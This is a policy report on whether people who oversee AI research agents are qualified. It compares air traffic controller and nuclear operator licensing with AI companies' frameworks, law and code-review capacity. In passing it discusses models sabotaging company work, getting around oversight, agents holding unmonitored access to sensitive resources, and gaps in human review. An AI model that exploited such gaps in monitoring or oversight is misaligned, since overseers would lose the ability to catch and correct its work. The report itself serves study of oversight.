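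Provisional inability probably works better for fatigue than for incompetence, because tired people often know they are tired. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the programmers who missed a fault were confident their code was correct, so a rule that relied on their doubts would have stopped few of them. European controllers also have to pass assessments that don't depend on how confident they feel.

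### Who may instruct and who may assess

Since May 2026, the amended regulation has required anyone who gives practical training to hold a controller's licence with an instructor endorsement. The exception is for some military controllers, who may teach on simulators. The more detailed rules due in 2029 add experience requirements:

| Role | Experience required |
|---|---|
| On-the-job instructor | At least two years in the type of control and the last six months in the job they teach |
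| Assessor for a unit endorsement | At least two years in the type of control and the last year in the job they assess |
| Assessor of new on-the-job instructors | At least three years as an on-the-job instructor |

Instructors and assessors must also complete a course and pass an assessment in teaching or assessing, and their endorsements last three years. If an assessor watching a trainee on live traffic isn't an on-the-job instructor, one must also be present, because the trainee is controlling real aircraft and somebody has to be able to take over.

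Assessors need practical experience as well as theoretical knowledge. In a published answer from 2015, EASA considered a human factors expert who teaches future instructors. It said the expert might be the best person to give the course, but couldn't assess the students without having worked as a controller and instructor. EASA reasoned that only someone with that background could keep traffic safe during the assessment and fully judge the skills involved.

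These requirements mean that Pavel's assessor will usually be a colleague, and people may be reluctant to fail someone they work with. To make an assessment more independent, the regulation lets the aviation authority temporarily authorise an assessor who holds the same rating at another unit. That assessor is less likely to know Pavel but will also know less about his airport. An AI company would have the same difficulty if only a few people understood an experiment well enough to judge its overseer, and they all worked on the same team.

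### The American route and what it costs

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs and trains most civilian controllers. Applicants without experience take an aptitude test and need medical and security clearance. They then spend four to six months at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025). Academy graduates train at a facility, where they qualify for one position after another until they are fully certified. Experienced controllers can skip the academy. The whole process takes two to six years.

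The National Academies' figures show how many people complete it and how long they take. The FAA ranks its facilities by complexity, with level 12 the highest, and the times below run from the start of training to first full certification:

| | Fiscal 2010 | Fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at the academy | 7% | 21% |
| Failed in facility training | 11% | 9% |
| Achieved full certification | 81% | 61% |
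| Still in training when the review was written | 0% | 7% |
| Average time at a level 5 facility | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Average time at a level 12 facility | 2.8 years | 4.3 years |

The academy's failure rate peaked at 41% in fiscal 2017 and was 26% in fiscal 2024. The Department of Transportation's inspector general puts the 2024 rate above 30% (AIN, 2026). The National Academies' figure may be lower because it counts all new hires, including those who skipped the academy.

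A lower completion rate makes each certified controller more expensive. To gain 100 certified controllers, the FAA would have to hire about 123 people at the 2010 rate and about 164 at the 2019 rate. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA forecasts that it will lose 1,711 people in fiscal 2026, including 743 trainees who leave at the academy and 208 who leave during facility training. These trainees account for more than half of the expected losses and outnumber retirements by more than four to one.

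Hiring more people therefore produces qualified staff slowly. In fiscal 2024, the FAA hired 1,811 controllers, but the number who had certified at least once rose by only 108. In April 2026, the FAA had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and a target of 12,563. About 1,000 others had certified before but were training again because they had moved. Ryan reports in *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* that the target had recently fallen from 14,633. The FAA's new calculation assumes that controllers are available to work traffic for more of their time.

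A shortage of qualified people also makes it harder to train new ones. Nearly all the academy's teachers are former controllers, and the FAA struggles to find enough of them. Retired controllers on contract can teach in classrooms and on simulators, but they can't supervise trainees handling live traffic, partly because they no longer know a facility's current practice. Working controllers have to do that in addition to their own jobs. A busy facility may also assign trainees to positions they have already qualified for, which helps that day but delays their full certification.

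The FAA's spending on controllers' overtime rose from $77 million in 2015 to $259 million in 2025. The agency warns that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout, and fatigue is one of the reasons a European controller has to stop work. A demanding qualification standard can therefore undermine safety if it leaves too few controllers to share the shifts.

Besides the standard, budget cuts in 2013, a government shutdown and the pandemic contributed to the shortage by disrupting hiring and training. The FAA also says that controllers spend only about four hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic, and that raising this to five would meet its staffing target without any more certified controllers.

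A demanding standard doesn't explain all the failures. The failure rate in facility training barely changed between 2010 and 2019, while the academy's tripled. If the academy had only become better at finding people who would have failed later, fewer should have failed at the facilities and the overall completion rate should have stayed about the same. Weaker applicants, stricter marking or worse teaching could each explain the change. When the inspector general opened an audit in February 2026, it cited a shortage of qualified instructors and an outdated curriculum. TripInfo reports that the FAA agreed the earlier failure rate was "unacceptable" and said it had since improved.

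An AI company that wanted only qualified overseers to accept agents' work would likewise have to start training people well before it needed them and release some of its best overseers to teach. It would also have to find out whether trainees who failed lacked ability or had been poorly taught.

### Whether tests and training predict performance

The FAA has reasonable evidence that its aptitude test measures something relevant to the job, but much less evidence that it identifies people who will become good controllers. The agency introduced the current test in 2016, after the previous one's questions and answers leaked. To validate an early version, a consulting firm gave it to 1,380 working controllers and compared their results with their supervisors' assessments of them. The firm also gave it to 620 academy students and compared their results with how they did in their final examinations.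 The FAA and its advisers then kept seven of the 15 abilities the firm had tested.

The inspector general found this process appropriate, but both comparisons have limits. The first included only controllers who had already qualified, so it contained none of the people a selection test is supposed to screen out. In the second comparison, the FAA used one test to predict the result of another a few months later. The National Academies note that the FAA had not evaluated whether high scorers later succeeded at their facilities. In 2023, the inspector general found that too few test takers had finished training to evaluate this.

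GAO has since analysed the FAA's records and found that aptitude scores "might be related" to later certification. This evidence is encouraging but weak, and certification reflects trainers' judgement and doesn't measure how safely someone works afterwards. GAO recommended that the FAA use its data to assess how it selects and trains controllers. In May 2026, the Department of Transportation replied that the FAA had built a dashboard combining hiring and training records. GAO was still reviewing it and had not closed the recommendation.

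Experience is a more promising predictor. Of the people the FAA hired with previous experience as controllers, 81% had certified by fiscal 2022 and another 11% were still training. Among academy graduates, the rate by fiscal 2019 was 55% at airport facilities and 46% at the centres that handle traffic between airports. Most experienced hires came from the military, which had already selected and trained them, so the difference can't all be due to experience. Even so, the figures suggest that having done a job predicts success at it elsewhere better than a few months at an academy does.

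From 2029, European rules will define a competency as a dimension of performance "used to reliably predict successful performance on the job". They will require trainees to demonstrate ten competencies during rating training, including situational awareness, decision-making and teamwork. The definition assumes that these competencies predict performance but doesn't show that they do. The rules also require assessors to observe trainees several times in different situations, and training organisations to keep their assessors consistent. Both requirements should make the results more reliable, but two assessors can agree about a trainee and still be wrong about how that person will perform in five years. The 90-day limit on breaks and the three-year limit on endorsements are also best treated as sensible judgements, since neither comes with evidence that a shorter or longer period would be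 less safe.

The best argument for the European assessment is that the assessor has to predict little about how a controller will handle ordinary work. The assessor watches Pavel do the job he will do the next day, and can see immediately if he lets two aircraft get too close. Emergencies still have to be tested in a simulator, on the assumption that he would respond the same way at work. An assessor who watched an overseer accept an agent's result would learn less, because if the agent had failed without any visible sign, the assessor would have no more warning than the overseer.

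## What AI companies and the law require of overseers now

A European air traffic controller can't direct aircraft unsupervised until an assessor has watched them do it. No leading AI company appears to have published a similar requirement for the people who direct its research agents, review the agents' work or approve large training runs, and no AI law in Europe or the United States clearly imposes one. The published rules mostly cover models and the decision to release them.

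### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It requires one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve decisions to develop or deploy models in light of the company's risk assessments. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to the Risk Reports, which explain every three to six months why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy sets no qualifications for the officer or for the "subject matter experts" who draft the reports.

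The policy barely mentions the people who supervise agents day to day. Its recommendations for the whole industry include code review as one way to limit a model's opportunities for sabotage. It doesn't specify who is competent to review code, or even that the reviewer has to be a person.

Anthropic is much more specific about outsiders. Anyone it selects to review a Risk Report must have significant experience with tests for dangerous AI capabilities, and should know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic has published nothing similar about what its employees must know to accept an agent's work. It may see less need to, because it hired them and can watch them work, though this doesn't reveal who misses silent failures.

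One part of the policy could give a competence rule some force. Anthropic commits to keeping safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them, or to reporting noteworthy changes. If a Risk Report described a test for code reviewers, Anthropic would have to disclose that it had dropped the test. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

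Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's risks and advises the company's leadership. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework extends safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These versions govern decisions about models and set no standard for the researcher who supervises an agent. Both are more than a year old, but Bodkin and colleagues found the same gap in newer proposals for pausing development, which depend on a model's capabilities, signs of misalignment, or limits on computing.

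Anthropic's case that its models are safe depends partly on its staff. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) considered how likely a model was to sabotage the company's work and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged this very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing everything they did, but highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. It offered these as illustrative extremes and said the risk would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. By February, Anthropic was already using its best model both with and without a human operator.

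The safeguards in the February report include "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage", which presumably means that staff notice when something looks wrong. The effectiveness of this safeguard depends on the share of problems that staff notice.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block a harmful action. It also covers the review Anthropic conducts before using a new model internally. Another section discloses a lapse in which, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

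METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's case that the risk from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

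If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, Anthropic will depend more on its reviewers with each stronger model. This may already be happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The October review provides no evidence on how good the human reviewers are, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. They could judge Anthropic's description of its safeguards but couldn't test the people who operate them.

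### Rules that companies may not have published

AI companies may have unpublished rules for overseers. Anthropic does withhold a lot of information. It gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

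That aim would justify hiding a training course built on the company's own failed experiments, but not the fact that reviewers have to pass a test. Disclosing that fact would reassure the public without helping competitors, so a company with a demanding test would have good reason to mention it. The silence is therefore some evidence that no such test exists.

A safety policy that doesn't mention qualifications for overseers isn't strong evidence that the company has none, because companies spread their rules over many documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves legal requirements to separate compliance frameworks, and the company's website lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside it. Software companies also normally keep private their team handbooks and their rules about who can approve changes to particular parts of the code. The safest conclusion is that no company has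 published a qualification for overseers and that a strict one probably doesn't exist, though less formal requirements may well exist.

### How closely staff read agents' work

Accounts by company staff, collected by Bodkin and colleagues, also suggest that any unpublished rule is not strict. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code any more, wrote that colleagues are coming to depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who uses the pseudonym roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another produced. Roon added that this is recent and that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code".

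These are personal remarks by two people, and Selsam's come from a statement about the dangers of AI. They can't show how common the habit is, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI enforces a general rule that a person must read all the code an agent writes.

In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, placed Anthropic at step 3 of a scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4". At step 3, automatic reviews and controls on agents' inputs act as guardrails, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, most of them started by Claude, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that anyone understands the work.

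Managing by exception can work well if the software flags the right cases, but it also changes what an overseer needs to be good at. A reviewer who reads every change learns what normal work looks like from the many sound ones, while someone who sees only flagged cases has to learn that another way.

Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing it instead. One employee had already gone about five months without writing any code. The company warns that human review will then limit the speed of work, but one of its own examples suggests that reviewers' understanding could be a bottleneck too. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to hold so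 much unfamiliar code in their heads. Anyone reviewing the fixes would have had the same difficulty.

Anthropic's automated reviewer can take over part of the job. The company found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is encouraging because engineers and existing checks had missed those bugs. But the figure can't be used to compare the software with human reviewers, because the sample excludes every bug that people caught, so they necessarily score zero on it. Anthropic also didn't give a false alarm rate, and a reviewer that flagged a third of all changes at random would catch about a third of the bugs.

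Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that by 2026 AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it. His statement is the closest thing Google has to a published rule on who accepts agents' code, but it does not cover how much an engineer must understand before approving it.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Companies don't publish their code-review records, but open-source projects do. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. For each accepted change, they checked whether a person other than its author had formally reviewed it and how many comments people had left on particular lines.

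They separated out 42 high-volume accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, usually with automation tools. These accounts are especially relevant here because an overseer with many agents would produce a similar number of changes.

| | Early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a person reviewed: ordinary accounts, no sign of AI use | 78% (March) | 79% (March) |
| Changes a person reviewed: ordinary accounts, signs of AI use | None detected | 72% (March) |
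| Changes a person reviewed: high-volume accounts | 48% (March) | 24% (March) |
| Comments per 1,000 lines: no sign of AI use | 4.0 (first quarter) | About 1.8 (June) |
| Comments per 1,000 lines: signs of AI use | None detected | About 1.4 (June) |

People still review most changes from ordinary accounts. Weighting projects by their number of regular contributors removes the gap in review rates between changes with and without signs of AI, so the gap may reflect a few busy projects. Review of changes from high-volume accounts has fallen much further, and those accounts' share of accepted changes rose from about 5% to 15%. Some of the fall comes from projects new to the sample. Among projects active throughout, the typical review rate for high-volume accounts was still about 40%.

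Comments per thousand lines have fallen by more than half, but reviewers may not be commenting less in total. The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. At the average comment rates, that much code would have received about 25 comments in the earlier quarter and 25 to 32 in the later one. This estimate is rough because the comment rates cover only reviewed code, not everything people submitted. It suggests that reviewers are putting in about as much effort as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

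Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code needs fewer. An agent may have fixed the obvious problems before a person reviewed the code, or an automated reviewer may have raised them. The analysis also counts lines in generated files, which few people comment on. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat the figures as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that people understand less.

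The figures are weaker still as evidence about AI companies' private work. Volunteers and outside contributors write much open-source code, so a project has more reason to check it than a company has to check a colleague's. A company can also require reviews in a way that a volunteer project can't. But agents do a far larger share of the work inside the leading companies. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI in only 17% of changes by mid-2026, a minimum because many tools leave no trace. If the volume of code dilutes reviewers' attention, the effect could be worse at those companies.

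### The EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closer than any other AI law to a competence rule for overseers. It requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system.

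These abilities are sensible to require, and most would suit an overseer of research agents. But neither article defines "necessary competence" or requires a test, and Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how much an overseer has to understand.

Both articles also apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. AI research isn't one of the eight areas, but employment is, which leads to odd results. Article 26 would require competence of the person overseeing an agent that evaluates the performance of an AI company's researchers, but not of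 the person overseeing an agent that chooses the training data for the company's next model.

The duties do not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. In June 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 4 is broader because it doesn't depend on the level of risk. In its original form, in effect since February 2025, it requires companies that provide or use AI systems to do what they can to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy" for their work. This seems to cover an engineer directing a coding agent. Under the European Commission's guidance, however, a company needn't measure what its employees know or give them a certificate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the companies' duty with one on governments to encourage AI literacy, which would have weakened the rule.

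An AI company could also argue that the Act doesn't reach its research at all. Article 2 contains two exemptions:

- The Act doesn't apply to AI systems or models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- It doesn't apply to research, testing or development on an AI system or model before the company puts it on the market or into service.

The first exemption probably doesn't cover an agent such as Claude Code, which Anthropic also sells to the public for ordinary programming. The second is more useful to a company because it covers developing a model that isn't yet on the market, which includes testing a data filter for that model with an agent. A court could decide either way on whether it also covers the use of the agent, which may itself already be on sale. The answer hardly matters for Articles 14 and 26, because the agent isn't high-risk.

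Gardhouse and colleagues find a more general problem with the Act's approach to oversight. The Act treats an AI system as a product with stable risks and a person in charge, so its approach doesn't suit agents meant to operate largely on their own.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on AI companies whose models pose systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet those duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risks within the organisation and giving the responsible people adequate resources. Under the code, teams that evaluate models should also have suitable expertise. This competence requirement covers people who test a finished or nearly finished model for dangers. The code sets no qualification for researchers who accept an agent's experiments while the model is still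 in development.

### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of a company's internal work than the EU's rules on high-risk systems do. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

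California's SB 53 lets each developer decide how to manage the risks, and doesn't mention the competence of overseers. But the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. If a company's framework required agents' overseers to pass a test, the state could enforce that requirement. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such a test out of the framework.

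The law also protects employees who deal with the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to public safety. Some overseers would qualify, such as the person who handles security alerts. An overseer who reported that nobody on the team understood an important system would be protected only if they had good reason to think this created such a danger; a useless data filter, for example, wouldn't be dangerous enough.

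New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and takes much the same approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The short deadline puts some indirect pressure on companies to have people who can recognise an incident quickly, but the law concerns what companies report, and they can't report an incident that no overseer notices.

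Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could in principle assess whether a company's reviewers are competent. But if they mainly compare the company's conduct with its published framework, they will have no standard for judging reviewers unless the company has written one.

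The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement an accord that the White House announced in September.

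Those standards are the earliest opportunity to set a common rule for overseers, because "internal controls" could easily include who may approve an agent's work. In accounting, such controls often require a second person to approve a transaction. A similar rule for agents would specify who must approve the work without ensuring that they understand it. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw from it.

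### The management standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and companies can hire an accredited auditor to certify that they meet it. Clause 7.2 requires an organisation to determine the competence needed by people whose work affects its AI performance. The organisation must make sure those people are competent through education, training or experience, and keep documents as evidence.

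Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under the standard. Anthropic's covers research and development that supports its Claude models, and OpenAI's covers its products and the development of its models. Both companies should therefore have some written account of the competence their staff need, and the certificates are the best evidence that such unpublished requirements exist. Outsiders can't tell whether those requirements mention agents, and neither company has published its statement of applicability, the document that lists which of the standard's controls it applies.

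Bodkin and colleagues write that the standard doesn't address what the staff involved understand. That is slightly too strong, given clause 7.2, but they are right that certification doesn't establish that understanding. The company chooses the level of competence and the evidence for it, and an auditor checks that the process exists and that the company follows it. A degree certificate and a record of a half-day course could be enough. The auditor doesn't have to test whether staff can find the fault in a faulty experiment.

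US bank regulators have more experience than most with requiring companies to check their models. They expect banks to have their models validated, document them and log problems. Their 2026 revision of the guidance left out generative and agentic AI because the technology was new and changing quickly, so it doesn't give AI companies a ready-made standard for agents.

### Three occupations compared

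Nuclear power and air traffic control test people differently, but in both, an authority outside the employer has to approve the testing arrangements. AI companies decide for themselves what their overseers need to know. That could change, because Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

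Bodkin and colleagues suggest caution about the comparison because reactors and other licensed technologies rest on well-understood principles, whereas nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. An examiner couldn't fairly fail an overseer for not knowing something that nobody in the field knows. But much of what an overseer has to check is better understood, including how a script computes a score and how much results vary between seeds.

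| | US nuclear reactor operators | European air traffic controllers | Overseers at leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Employer's training, a medical examination and at least five significant control manipulations | Initial training, a medical certificate and a student licence before handling live traffic | No published requirement specific to overseeing agents |
| Testing | Written paper, simulator scenarios and a walk-through | Theory examinations, then an assessor watches the trainee handle live traffic | No published test |
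| Scope | One facility and the controls named on the licence | A type of control, and particular positions at one unit | No published limits on which agents or kinds of work a person may oversee |
| Currency | 56 or 60 hours on shift each quarter, an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years | No break longer than 90 days, minimum hours set by the unit and reassessment at least every three years | No published minimum of recent practice and no published retesting |
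| Outside control | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves or writes the examination and issues the licence | The aviation authority issues the licence and approves the unit's competence scheme | State laws on published frameworks and incident reports, Illinois audits from 2028, voluntary certification and outside reviews; none clearly requires a test of overseers |

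## Setting competence requirements and a training course for overseers

An AI company that wanted to qualify its overseers could follow the same sequence as the nuclear industry: analyse the job, write down what it requires, train people, authorise them and keep them in practice. Unlike a power plant, it would also have to deal with a workload that can multiply overnight when it starts more agents, and with agents that it replaces every few months.

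### What a course can't supply

Training can make people better at finding faults, but they also need the means to look for them and the power to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. The paper focuses on high-risk uses such as hiring software, so the last two columns below adapt the conditions to research agents.

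| Condition | Meaning | What training can supply | What the employer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it | How to pause a run without losing data | A stop control that works, and permission to use it |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to see a risk and choose a response | What to check, and what a sound result looks like | Full records of the agent's work, and time to read them |
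| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | How to notice that attention is slipping | Reasonable hours, breaks and varied work |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | What the job is for | Pay and promotion that don't reward approving more |

Sterz and colleagues argue that competence makes a person more likely to meet the four conditions for effective oversight, rather than being a fifth condition. By their definition, even a brilliant reviewer is ineffective if nobody acts on their objections. They use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to work, such as a broken stop button. A stop request that sits in a manager's inbox until the run has finished would also be a pseudo-option.

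Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much each condition matters. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, provides weak evidence that the conditions affect one another. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured feelings, not how many faults people caught, but an overseer who expects to be ignored has little reason to open the logs.

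Fitting intentions are especially hard to ensure in research, because the person who proposed an experiment usually wants it to succeed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee work whose approval benefits them. But the person who proposed the experiment often knows it best, so under a strict separation the company would lose some of the subject knowledge that helps people catch faults. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers accept their own agents' results while the consequences stay within their own project, and to require an outsider's approval once colleagues will build on those results.

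### Analysing the job and writing the requirements

Current overseers' accounts of their work could be a misleading basis for competence requirements, even though asking them is the easiest way to analyse the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers reviewing agents' work mostly skimmed it. They treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done and passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. The study defends these habits as necessary adaptations to having too much to read, but even if they are, a standard based on them would certify people for skimming.

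The analyst therefore also needs a collection of faults that the company discovered late. For each fault, the analyst works out who could have caught it, when, from what evidence, and in how many minutes. The analyst needs separate lists for reviewing code and handling security alerts.

Each item on the list then has to be written as something an examiner can observe. "Understands statistics" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "Given the records of a finished experiment, the overseer states within 30 minutes how many variants the agent tried, whether both sides of the comparison had the same number of attempts, and whether chance could explain the gain." Writing it this way also shows that the employer has to provide records of the runs the agent discarded, since nobody can meet the requirement without them.

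A competence standard requires agreement only on the judgements it tests, so a company can set one even though AI research has no settled body of knowledge. It could give five experienced researchers ten old results whose outcomes it now knows, and ask each researcher to judge them independently. The cases on which all five agree and are right can serve as the standard. The company has no grounds for failing a trainee who takes either side in a case that divided the researchers.

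The objection probably holds for the hardest questions, such as whether an experiment shows that a future model will be safe. For those, a company should ask several people and record their disagreements rather than certify one person to decide alone.

### Who can start, and what they may accept

A company could base entry on a degree, years of experience or a sample of the candidate's work. Degrees are easy to check, but US rules don't require reactor operators to have one. Years of experience mean less than they used to, now that an engineer can go five months without writing any code. A work sample takes longer to assess but is closest to the job, provided the candidate produces it without AI. It should test knowledge of the research area rather than skill with agents, because subject knowledge seems to matter more for catching faults.

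A company can then limit each authorisation in two ways, by research area and by the harm an error could do. Air traffic control's endorsements are a model for the first limit, and the lighter licences for low-risk reactors for the second. The levels of harm might look like this:

| If the work is wrong | Example | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the researcher's own project suffers, and the error is easy to undo | A script that draws a chart | Anyone who uses agents |
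| Colleagues build on the error | A data filter that enters the recipe for the next model | A qualified overseer in that area who didn't propose the work |
| The error is very expensive, hard to undo or hides a danger | A large training run, wider permissions for agents, or a test of whether a model is safe | Two qualified overseers who judge it separately |

Much of what agents produce belongs at the lowest level. Kwa (2026) describes colleagues at METR generating code that nobody would have written by hand, such as a tool that displays how a project's tasks depend on one another. Making a qualified overseer check that tool would waste the overseer's scarce time.

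Overseers' time could be very scarce if few people qualify. Suppose a company's agents produce 40 results a day, each result takes 90 minutes to judge, and an overseer can spend four hours a day judging. The company needs 15 overseers to judge them all. If only six people qualify, they can judge 16 results a day. That is enough if the company only needs to check results that could affect other people's work, and there are no more than 16 of those a day. If there are 30, the company has to slow its agents, train more people or use results that no qualified person has checked.

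The standard reveals this shortage rather than creating it, because the people who failed were already approving work they couldn't judge. But it can also make oversight worse if the few who pass take on everyone else's reviews and start to rush. A company has to weigh that risk when it sets the pass mark.

### How much one overseer can review

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, states the limit on review as a condition:

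V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. Training might reduce L a little. If the company starts enough agents, V × L will exceed C however good its overseers are.

For code, L depends on how fast a person can read and still find faults. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied developers who reviewed their own programs. Reviews done at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects. Reading speed still made a significant difference after controlling for the developers' ability, which suggests that skill doesn't make up for reading too fast.

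Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, reports a similar pattern from industry. At an organisation that made avionics software, colleagues inspected code at about 214 lines an hour and removed 68% of the defects present, while developers reviewing their own code covered about 709 lines an hour and removed 14%. At a second organisation, colleagues removed 65% at 64 lines an hour, and developers reviewing their own code removed 25% at 332. Speed may not be the only cause of the difference, because people may be worse at seeing their own mistakes. The colleagues who read 64 lines an hour removed no larger a share of defects than those who read 214, which suggests that slowing down eventually stops helping.

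AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* sets a higher limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour, in sessions of less than 60 minutes, and concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code.

OpenAI has published figures for how much code an agent can hand to its overseers. Three engineers directed Codex, the company's coding agent, on a new software project. In five months they accepted about 1,500 changes and ended up with roughly a million lines. That is about 670 lines per change and, at the 3.5 changes per engineer per day that OpenAI reports, about 2,300 lines a day for each engineer. Suppose an overseer can read code for three hours a day:

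| Reading speed | Hours needed for 2,300 lines | Share read in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 11.5 | 26% |
| 500 lines an hour | 4.6 | 65% |
| 770 lines an hour | 3.0 | 100% |

An overseer who reads all the code in three hours is reading faster than the avionics developers who removed 14% of defects. At 200 lines an hour, an overseer who chose what to read at random would find only 26% of the faults in three hours, even if they caught every fault in the code they read. An ordinary reviewer given the full 11.5 hours needed to read all the code at that rate would find about twice as many. Skill in choosing what to read would help the first overseer, but to match the ordinary reviewer they would have to pick out the quarter of the code that contains half of the faults.

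Agents may also write longer code than people. Kwa's very rough estimate, from only ten developers, is that people produced about 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of work when they could use AI. Even if an overseer could read such code 1.8 times as fast without missing more errors, 2,300 lines would take more than six hours.

Judging experimental results also takes time. At OpenAI, agents run for 24.8 hours per researcher per working day. If we assume that each result takes an agent four hours to produce and an overseer 90 minutes to judge, one researcher's agents create 9.3 hours of judging a day. Some of the top 1% of users at OpenAI run more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which on the same assumptions would take more than 22.5 hours a day to judge.

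Capable people can do worse work when they have less time. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that patent examiners whose promotion cuts their hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Promotion presumably doesn't make an examiner less competent, so the lost time is a likelier cause.

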